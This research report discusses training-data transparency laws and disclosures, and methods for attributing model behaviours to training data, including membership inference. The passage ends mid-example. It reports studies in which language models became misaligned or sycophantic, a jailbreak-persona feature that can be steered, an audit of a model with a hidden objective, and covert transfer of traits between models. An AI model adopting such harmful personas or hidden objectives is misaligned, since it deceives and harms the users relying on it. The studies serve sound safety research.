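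xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general over the law in December 2025. The company argued that the law forces it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The judge was deciding whether xAI had shown that it was likely to win, so the ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

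xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in July in support of the law. It argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require accurate information about commercial products. The two sides were still submitting written arguments that summer.

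### Scores for thirteen companies

Before most of the European summaries appeared, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall partly reflects stricter criteria, including 55 new indicators.

Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including its five largest sources of licensed or synthetic data. Another five cover the data's properties: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider can access it, and whether someone else could recreate it.

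| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
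| Midjourney, V7 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

The data properties are more relevant to concept attribution, but companies disclose less about them. AI21 Labs, for example, scored 92% for explaining how it acquired its data and 0% for describing the data itself. Even IBM's perfect scores don't mean anyone could look up how often flattery appears in its data, because the content indicator covers broad subject areas.

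One of the acquisition indicators could help an investigation of sycophancy. It covers whether a company discloses the instructions it gave to people who wrote or rated training examples. If the company told raters to prefer warm, encouraging answers, that would suggest a possible cause of the sycophancy, which an investigator could test.

### What an open release contains

Several companies in the table, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, let anyone download their models, but a downloadable model may come without its training data. Such models are often called open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model with its data and training code.

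The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, did the same with OLMo 3 in November 2025. Wan and colleagues score only companies, so it is not in their index. The institute released data for each stage of training:

| Stage | What the institute published |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining | About 6 trillion tokens from Dolma 3, a corpus of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text |
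| Later pretraining | About 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as maths and coding, then a set of long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The prompts and answers in Dolci |
| Preference training | Dolci's pairs of chosen and rejected answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci's prompts and the means of scoring answers |

Ai2 also released the training code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. An investigator can therefore search the training data for deceptive dialogues or medical advice, read them, and find out at which stage the model learned from them. With enough computing power, the investigator could also remove them and retrain the model. This is why so many attribution studies use OLMo models.

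The release omits some of the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning text, and readers can't use the release to trace where those models' own tendencies came from.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators have access that the public doesn't. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

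These arrangements give evaluators access like an employee's, which doesn't necessarily include the ability to search the pretraining corpus or the reward records. Being able to search either could make a large difference to attribution, as it apparently did in Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective. If Goodfire had a commercial model's training data, it could try the probe method it used on OLMo 2 on that model.

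Even then, other researchers would have to take much of the result on trust, because they couldn't repeat the search and a company might redact the passages that support the attribution.

### Why developers withhold data

Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to reveal as little as possible about their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, and a detailed list of sources could help the next person who sues. By contrast, one aim of the Commission's summaries is to help copyright holders find out what data companies used.

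Companies also regard their data as a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports xAI's argument that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes a court filing in which xAI calls AB 2013 a "roadmap" for competitors. The argument is plausible for the exact mix of sources, which the Commission lets companies keep secret, but much weaker for a general description. xAI has since published a European summary for Grok 4.5, so it can evidently describe its data in some form without giving away too much.

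A lawyer quoted in the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* replies that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. Wan and colleagues add that secrecy is partly a choice, because IBM met every indicator on data and computing resources while Mistral and Midjourney met none. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies tend to disclose more in the index. IBM's example may not show what a consumer chatbot company could disclose without losing an advantage.

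Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, but it doesn't explain why a company can't name the websites it scraped. Privacy can also be a reason to disclose, since people can't ask a company to delete their data if they don't know the company has it.

Publishing some text could help people misuse a model. If a developer removed documents on biological threats from its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, releasing those documents as a collection would make them easier to find. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some kinds of information. But a developer could let trusted researchers search sensitive text privately, or publish only the number of documents on a topic.

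Producing the summaries also takes work, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded AI companies should be able to manage it. The high grades of small developers such as Pleias support this.

### What an investigator would still need

For concept attribution, an investigator ideally needs five things, which the two commercial summaries and the OLMo 3 release provide to very different degrees:

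| Needed for attribution | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 summaries | OLMo 3 release |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable text | No text, and no version given for Common Crawl | Text for pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training |
| Concept labels | Broad types of content | Sources and some topics, but no full set of labels for traits such as flattery |
| Training order | None | Separate data for each stage, with code and checkpoints |
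| Reward signals | Anthropic mentions preference data, but neither company describes its rewards | Preference pairs and the means of scoring answers |
| Source of synthetic data | OpenAI names GPT-5.4, and Anthropic names no model | Many of the models that wrote it, though often not what those models learned from |

Searchable text matters most, because researchers can often make up for missing labels. Guide Labs labelled a whole corpus for Atlas, and Bhalla and colleagues found concepts in Dolci that nobody had labelled in advance. Neither would have been possible with only a list of sources.

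Without the training order, an investigator can't answer even simple questions about training stages. OpenAI's summary combines data from all stages, so nobody could use it to repeat Yang and colleagues' comparison of flattery in supervised fine-tuning and preference training. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose when they first used their datasets, which might give a rough order of the datasets but not the order of individual examples.

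The source of synthetic data can matter even when the text is available. Cloud and colleagues passed a preference for owls from one model to another through plain numbers, and an investigator who knew which model wrote the numbers could have examined that model. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a modified version of an earlier model. Such hidden transfer generally fails between models with different starting parameters, so GPT-5.4 is less likely to have passed traits to GPT-5.5 in this way. GPT-5.5 could still have learned about goblins from text that mentioned them.

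## What can a substitute corpus or model show?

Investigators who can't read a model's training data can search an open dataset instead, or study another model whose data they can read. These substitutes can show what kinds of text express a concept and suggest causes worth testing, but not which documents the original model learned from. Findings about a whole dataset seem to carry over between models better than rankings of individual examples do.

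### Finding the features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked which web texts gave rise to the features that drive emergent misalignment. They used four downloadable models whose pretraining data is undisclosed: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

For each of three subjects (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one copy of every model on 5,400 questions with subtly harmful answers and another copy on harmless answers. They then gave both copies 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour. For each sparse-autoencoder feature i, they calculated

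Δᵢ = average activation in the harmful copy − average activation in the harmless copy

Changes that come from training on medicine itself appear in both copies and largely cancel out. The researchers read the labels of the 200 features that rose most for each subject and picked 25 to 39 features per model whose labels were about harm, manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training).

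Next they steered the harmless copies with each chosen feature and had a language model judge 240 answers. Of the 126 features, 25 produced misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. In the other three models, the researchers tried 50 random features from the same lists, and these almost never had such an effect. Steering the harmful copies away from some of the chosen features made them much safer, in one case cutting misaligned answers to about 1%.

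Steering worked on copies that had never seen the harmful answers, so the features existed before the models were trained on those answers. The features could still have formed in post-training, because all four models had already been trained to act as assistants. Gemma 3's strongest feature responds to jailbreak attempts. Developers may include such attempts in safety training, and a search of web pages would not reveal that source.

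### Ranking a million web pages

Vetter and colleagues used Dolma 3, the open pretraining data for OLMo 3, as a substitute corpus. Its developers had sorted the web pages into 24 topics, such as politics and adult content (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Vetter and colleagues sampled a million pages, with equal numbers from each topic, and ran them through the models. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation over the whole page.

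For Gemma 3's jailbreak persona, the top 1,000 pages were largely about villains. Other features led to pages about domination and what the researchers call "harmful agency", including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes. The top pages for sarcasm features shared a mocking tone but no common subject, so a developer who filtered training data by topic would miss most of these pages.

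Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the features whose labels mentioned such things, and labels depend on the texts used to write them. Steering gives independent evidence that the features matter, but not that the labels describe them fully.

How the researchers sampled and scored the pages also limits what the ranking can show. Because every topic had the same number of pages, the results don't indicate how common villain stories are in real training data. Averaging over a page favours pages written in one style throughout, so a long forum thread with one flattering reply would rank low for a flattery feature. A million pages is also a small sample, and scanning them took up to eight days for Gemma 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus of about 3 billion documents, which would take more than 60 years to scan at that speed.

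### Training on the pages

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one of its features, using "Tell me about this" as the prompt every time. The feature became more active for 21 of the 23 features, and 8 of these rose enough to be among the 200 most amplified. If each feature were equally likely to rise or fall, 21 of 23 would hardly ever rise by chance. But fine-tuning on raw web pages also makes a model answer less like an assistant, which might itself raise features for role-play or mockery. The researchers don't report how many features rose after fine-tuning on random pages.

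A harder test was whether the pages could make a model misaligned. For each of three features, the researchers took the top 50,000 pages. Language models scored these pages for quality and harmful content, wrote a question that each page could answer, and picked the best 1,000 pairs of questions and pages. For one version of the data, a language model removed menus and other clutter from each page but kept its content and tone. For a synthetic version, it wrote a new question and answer, using the page only as a starting point.

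The table shows the results for Gemma 3, with 1,000 training examples and the same learning rate in each case:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked pages, tidied up | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random pages | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic pairs based on top-ranked pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. A lower learning rate reduced the incoherence but also the misalignment, and Gemma 2 and Llama behaved similarly. The synthetic pairs made Gemma 3 misaligned but still coherent, though far less often than the original harmful medical advice, which did so 35% of the time with more than five times as many examples.

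The tidied pages also came with questions, so we can't attribute the difference to the question-and-answer format alone. In the synthetic version, a language model had written a new question and a new answer for each page, so the cause could be either the directness of the answers or something about model-written prose. Vetter and colleagues propose separating these by having people write answers with the same content. They also suggest that pretraining may already have given the model a villainous persona, and that the synthetic pairs attach it to the assistant's role.

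Content seems to matter as well, because pairs based on top-ranked pages produced more misalignment than pairs based on random ones. In the table's comparison, 25 of 240 answers were misaligned with top-ranked pages and 19 of 480 with random pages. The ratio of the odds is

(25/215) / (19/461) ≈ 2.8

The researchers made four such comparisons, using two Gemma models and two learning rates. All four found an effect in the same direction, with a combined odds ratio of 2.3, but only the one shown here was statistically significant by itself. Each condition was a single training run, and the answers came from only eight questions, so the statistics understate the uncertainty.

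A more serious problem with this comparison is that the top-ranked pages had also passed a filter that favoured harmful content, while the random pages had not. The filter, rather than the feature ranking, could have caused the extra misalignment. To test this, the researchers could apply the same filter to a large random sample and build synthetic pairs from the pages that remain.

One result suggests that the general theme matters more than the exact feature. Gemma 2 became misaligned more often after training on pairs from pages ranked by Gemma 3's feature (10.83%) than on pairs from pages ranked by its own (7.08%).

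### Why the attribution is correlational

Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. They don't know whether any of the pages they found were in the four models' training data. Even if the pages were, they could activate a feature without having helped create it, as a villain story written after the models were trained would.

The fine-tuning tests don't close this gap, because they show how a text affects a finished model that already has the feature. To learn what created the feature, researchers would have to add or remove such pages during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. Vetter and colleagues did not have the resources to do this.

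They argue that the real corpora are "likely similar in content" to Dolma 3, since both draw heavily on web crawls. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, give reasons for caution. They trained a small language model to identify whether a text came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb, three open corpora filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways. It was correct 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

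Much of that difference has little to do with concepts. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, bullet points and other formatting, accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%. The three corpora also had a similar mix of subjects. Corpora with different kinds of filter differed more in content. For example, FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, had much more text about science and education than the others.

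The filter could greatly affect how many villain stories remain in a corpus. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a web corpus by topic and found that 8.1% of it was entertainment. FineWeb-Edu's filter would reduce that share to 1.6%, while the filter for DCLM, another open corpus, would raise it slightly to 8.8%. If Google's filters for Gemma resembled FineWeb-Edu's, Gemma would have trained on far fewer pages about film and game villains than one would estimate from Dolma 3, and might have learned about villains mostly from novels or news.

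### Replacing the model

Investigators can't see a closed chatbot's parameters, so they can't calculate its gradients or activations. Zhang and colleagues tested whether another model can stand in for such a model. They trained substitutes on the same data as the target model and calculated TRAK scores from them. They used LDS to check whether the scores predicted how the target would behave after training on different subsets of the data.

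| Target | Substitute | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | Same design and size | 0.32 |
| | Same design, a quarter of the size | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet, 1.5% of the size | 0.21 |
| | Simple convolutional network | 0.14 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design and size | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 0.29 |
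| GPT-2 | Same design and size | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2, two-thirds of the size | 0.16 |
| | A GPT-2 with 3% of the parameters | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a substitute works if its architecture resembles the target's, even if its size differs, and that mismatched architectures fail. The results mostly support this, but an architecture's name is only a rough guide. ResNet-18 is in the same broad family as ResNet-9 but did worse than a simple convolutional network. The evidence for language models is also weak. The researchers didn't test a mismatched architecture for GPT-2, and GPT-2's own scores were so inaccurate that using a substitute could not make them much worse.

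An investigator who can send messages to a closed chatbot might train a substitute to imitate its answers. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the substitutes' outputs became more like the target's, but the attributions hardly improved. Two models can give similar answers even if their parameters would respond quite differently to the same training example.

Even networks with random parameters gave some signal in tests with image classifiers. Their TRAK scores had an LDS above zero, and using the scores to find deliberately mislabelled images worked better than chance. Since these networks had learned nothing, the signal must come from the data and the network's design. Heap and colleagues saw something similar with the features of random networks. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for any substitute. If the two rank the training examples similarly, the substitute's ranking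 is weak evidence of what the target learned.

All of these tests assume full access to the training data. Their results therefore support replacing the model when the data is known, but don't measure how well attribution works when the data is a substitute too. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution makes little sense without full access, and they expect laws such as the EU's AI Act to make training data more transparent. But the summaries that the Act requires contain no text to score.

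### When models disagree about the examples

A substitute language model has normally been pretrained differently from the target, so it could respond differently to the same examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this with emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3, Qwen and Llama models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, and estimated each example's influence on misalignment.

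Every model became misaligned, but the examples that mattered most differed between models. Correlations between models' rankings of the examples were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Rankings from the same model with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so the differences between models were much larger than chance differences between runs.

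Paulo and colleagues then retrained OLMo 3 to see which model's ranking was most useful. After training on all the career advice, OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. This rate fell to about 40% when they removed the 20% of examples that OLMo 3's own scores ranked highest, and rose to almost 55% when they removed the lowest-ranked 20%. Removing examples based on other models' scores usually shifted the rate in the same directions, but by less. There was no clear evidence that scores transfer better within a model family, such as from one Qwen model to another.

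The models that Paulo and colleagues used were all transformers and had the same fine-tuning data, yet their rankings differed. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' finding that architecture is what matters. Differences in pretraining are a likely reason for the different rankings. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) picked influential fine-tuning examples and rewrote the answers so that four open models would learn to admit when a question has no reliable answer. The rewriting worked in all four models, but the kind of example that had the largest effect by the end of training was not always the same. They also suggest differences in pretraining as the explanation.

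### Studying an open model instead

Another approach is to study the behaviour in a model with public training data instead of the closed model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes how Matlin and Chakraborty did this to find out where language models learn to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and moral choices. They estimated the influence of individual documents in OLMo's training data and added up the estimates by document type.

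In November 2026, Ai2 also released five small base models with public training code and intermediate checkpoints. *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents them as a low-compute way to study how models learn. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, small enough that more research groups could afford a real retraining test. However, a small model may not show the behaviour being investigated in a larger one.

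Ai2's OLMoTrace tool matches an OLMo 2 model's answer against all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). The developers first sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Each search step halves the remaining range, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

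The tool looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch:

score = p(token₁) × p(token₂) × …

A low score means a stretch is long or contains rare words. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, about one for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch. It then merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

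OLMoTrace finds web pages with the same words as the sentence "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and a reader can check whether those pages look reliable. It is less suited to tracing flattery. "You are so right" consists of very common words, so the tool would probably discard it and keep names or technical phrases of the same length.

### What an exact match proves

An exact match proves that the words occur in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the matching document or would have written something else without it. Ai2's announcement of OLMo 3, quoted by Willison, describes the tool as "tracing model outputs back to training data". In their paper, however, the tool's developers warn against treating the documents as causes or even as supporting evidence.

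Finding an exact match for a model's output in its training data does not show that the model needed that copy to produce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages.

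This was mostly because near-copies had survived the deletion, and the models could reconstruct the originals from them. When the researchers deleted any stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of cases remained, and these tended to be predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So a model may not have needed the document that exactly matches its output, and the absence of a match doesn't show that the model had no source.

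Small changes in the output can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share, and for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing would break up matches in prose the same way. For a concept that people can express in thousands of ways, exact matching will miss most of the relevant training data.

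### When a finding should transfer

The more general a claim is, the more likely it is to apply to another model. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the finding that bad advice causes misalignment held for every model, but the ranking of examples did not. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues' results make it plausible that fiction about villains helps models form a harmful persona, but they don't support the claim that Gemma 3 learned it from a particular fan page.

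A substitute model should also show the behaviour under investigation, and similar internal mechanisms should produce it. Adding the sycophancy direction made SmolLM3 much more flattering but hardly changed OLMo 3, so two open models can respond differently to the same intervention. The suspected cause must also exist in the substitute's data. Web pages about villains are probably in every large pretraining corpus, but nobody could have found OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality by studying OLMo.

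Investigators who use a substitute corpus could repeat the ranking on a second corpus that was filtered differently. Dolma 3 and FineWeb-Edu would suit the villain features because FineWeb-Edu probably contains much less entertainment. Few pages would appear in both, so investigators should compare themes, named by someone who doesn't know which corpus the pages came from. If villains rank highest in Dolma 3 and military history ranks highest in FineWeb-Edu, the feature may stand for something broader, such as the use of force. Agreement between the corpora would be encouraging but not conclusive, because both come from Common Crawl and could have the same gaps.

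The ranking should also beat simpler methods. If a keyword search or an untrained network selects the same pages, the model's features have added nothing. Investigators who train on the selected pages also need to train on a comparison set that passed through the same filters, and to repeat the training on each set with several random seeds.

The most informative check would be to try the method on a model whose training data is public. Researchers could treat OLMo 3 as if it were closed, rank pages from another corpus by OLMo 3's features, and record which themes they think produced a behaviour. Then they could run the same ranking on OLMo 3's real data and see how many of those themes appear again. To test whether the themes found in both caused the behaviour, they could pretrain small open models with and without the relevant pages. If the substitute corpus led them to the wrong causes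 even for OLMo 3, whose real data also comes largely from the web, there would be little reason to trust it for a closed model.

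## What can be recovered about missing data from the model itself?

Investigators can recover some information about a model's training data from the model itself, even if the developer discloses nothing. Broad questions are the easiest to answer, and tests for one particular document usually fail. For example, a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can reveal roughly how much of the tokenizer's own training text was French or computer code. Other methods can identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning, but they need a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so they reveal little about pretraining.

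### Testing for a single text

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the simplest test flags a text if the loss is below some threshold. But a model also has a low loss on any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard software licence. Better tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text:

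score(x) = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)

Both models give an easy text a high probability, so its easiness largely cancels out.

Any threshold will also flag some texts that the model never trained on, and the share of such texts flagged is the test's false-positive rate. To measure it, researchers need texts that were not in the training data but otherwise resemble those that were, and many have used dates to find them. The popular benchmark WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 or later. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting classifier that identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false-positive rate of 5%, without access to any language model. A high score on WikiMIA may therefore reflect only changes in Wikipedia between the two periods.

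Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using checkpoints saved during training. Because developers shuffle the training data, the texts before and after a checkpoint are of the same kind, but only the earlier ones can have affected it. In this comparison, none of six published tests did significantly better than chance at telling the two groups apart on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

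None of those six tests uses reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how much they help. Each text was in the training data of some reference models and not others, so the test can measure the loss on that text with and without training on it. It then checks which of the two the target model's loss fits better.

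Success was measured by AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training text higher than a random text the model wasn't trained on. Guessing gives 0.5. Among models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data for their size, an 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUC, 0.699, and the largest model, with about a billion parameters, reached only 0.553. Repetition made texts easier to detect. When a 44-million-parameter model went through half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

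### One document or a collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made an even closer comparison in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with a few thousand documents swapped in. They chose each of these documents by coin flip from a pair matched for source, length and difficulty. Their reference was Ai2's original model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps.

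Training on a document once raised the probability the model gave each of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to the document's partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But gains varied so much between documents that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the basic test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

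At these rates, most of the flagged documents would be false positives if few of the suspected documents were in the training data. Suppose an investigator tests 100,000 documents, of which the model trained on 200. The basic test would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 998 of the others, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar problem with the method that Hayes and colleagues used. Under realistic assumptions about how common training texts are, the method's precision drops substantially for models trained to avoid overfitting, though its ranking of texts remains informative.

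The evidence is much stronger for a collection, because differences between documents average out. The table shows how many matched pairs Banaei and colleagues needed for an 80% chance of detecting the inserted documents, at a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same data order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
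| Checkpoint from before the last 50 billion tokens | 0.603 | 87 |

Nobody outside the experiment would have the reference model in the top row. The one in the middle row is nearly as good, but training it requires the developer's recipe and data. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.566.

Detection also depends on the type of document, the number of exposures and the training that follows. StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, were far easier to detect than scientific papers. For papers, the detection rate rose from about 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for four and eight exposures each rest on only about 100 pairs. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Post-training removed only 11% of the average effect.

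### Why a positive test is not proof

Authors who sue an AI company may want to use membership inference to prove that a model trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it can't do this for a commercial model. A convincing proof needs a low false-positive rate, which for a text x means

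P(the test flags x, if the developer trained the model without x)

To estimate this, someone would have to train the same model without x, probably several times. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and couldn't afford the training. Banaei and colleagues could measure their error rates only because they controlled what went into the model.

Comparing the model's results on a text with its results on other texts doesn't establish whether the text was in the training data. Newer texts differ in subject and style. Texts from just after the model's cutoff date are more similar to those from just before it, but the developer may have last collected from that source years earlier, so neither group would be in the training data. An author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues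 imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne.

A publisher can get valid evidence by planting a random marker in advance. Suppose it draws one code from a million equally likely ones and hides it in a web page. Later it ranks all the codes by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the chosen code, that code is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so

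false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible codes and the test counts any rank in the top k as a detection. With N = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the rate is at most 1%. The calculation needs no second model, because the publisher knows every code it could have chosen. The code also has to be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it.

A positive result proves that the model trained on text containing the marker. A negative result doesn't rule out training on the publisher's text, because the developer may have removed the hidden marker or the model may not have remembered it. Markers also can't show whether a model trained on text collected before publishers began adding them.

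### What it means for a text to be in the data

Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim copying as evidence. If a short prompt makes a model produce several distinctive sentences from an article, the match is unlikely to be chance. But Liu and colleagues found that models retrained without certain passages could still complete up to 40% of them, so the model need not have seen that exact text.

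Liu and colleagues then tried to produce the effect deliberately. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a newspaper excerpt about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one method, they replaced tokens at different positions with random ones, so that no version shared a long run of tokens with the original. Fine-tuning on these versions taught a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters to complete one of the originals word for word, even when about half the tokens had been replaced. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked for many models, because a tokenizer splits "stRing" differently from "string".

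Developers commonly count a text as part of the training data if it shares a long enough run of tokens or characters with a training document. For example, Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens when it checked Llama 3's training data for test questions. Under such a rule, the corrupted versions don't count as containing the article, although together they contain nearly everything in it. A rule that accepted shorter runs would catch more of them but would also match unrelated documents that share a common phrase.

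Liu and colleagues suggest treating a group of similar texts as the unit of membership in some cases. This suits concept attribution, where the question is whether the training data included any flattery, not whether it included one particular compliment. A retraining test would then have to remove paraphrases and damaged copies of a text too, because removing only exact copies could underestimate the text's effect.

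### When the error is the signal

Membership tests are unreliable for single documents, but some of their errors give information about the subjects in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag texts that are merely similar to a training example. They conclude that the tests can identify groups of similar examples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably show which members of a group it trained on.

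Banaei and colleagues measured this effect for scientific papers. About 90% of the tokens they inserted came from papers on arXiv, where researchers post their work. Papers they had not inserted also became about 4% more likely per token, and inserted papers gained only about 2% more. In more than 99.9% of trials, someone who compared 13 held-out papers with StackExchange posts would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the papers.

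This is a serious source of error for a person trying to prove that a company used a particular paper, but for concept attribution it suggests a way to test a model's exposure to a subject. An investigator could compare the model with a similar reference model on newly written flattering dialogues, which neither can have seen, and on equally difficult blunt ones. If the model assigns higher probability than the reference does to the flattering dialogues but not to the blunt ones, it has probably had more training on flattery or something close to it.

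Nobody has shown that this works for a trait like flattery, which has a less distinctive vocabulary than scientific papers. The method needs a reference that matches the model in almost everything else, and few commercial models have one. Even a clear result would show only what the model trained on, not what caused it to flatter users.

### Working out a mixture from a tokenizer

Tokenizers provide information about the mixture of data without a reference model. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that most developers build them with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, which for English are single characters, and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. It might join "t" and "h" first, and "th" and "e" later. The tokenizer stores these merges in order, and many companies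 publish the list so that customers can estimate their costs.

Each merge reveals that one pair was more frequent than every other pair at that step. Suppose the text was a mixture of English and Python code, with these invented counts per 10,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 50 | 10 |
| "i" and "n" | 40 | 20 |
| Two spaces | 5 | 60 |

Let α be the share of English. If "th" was the first merge, it must have been more frequent than two spaces:

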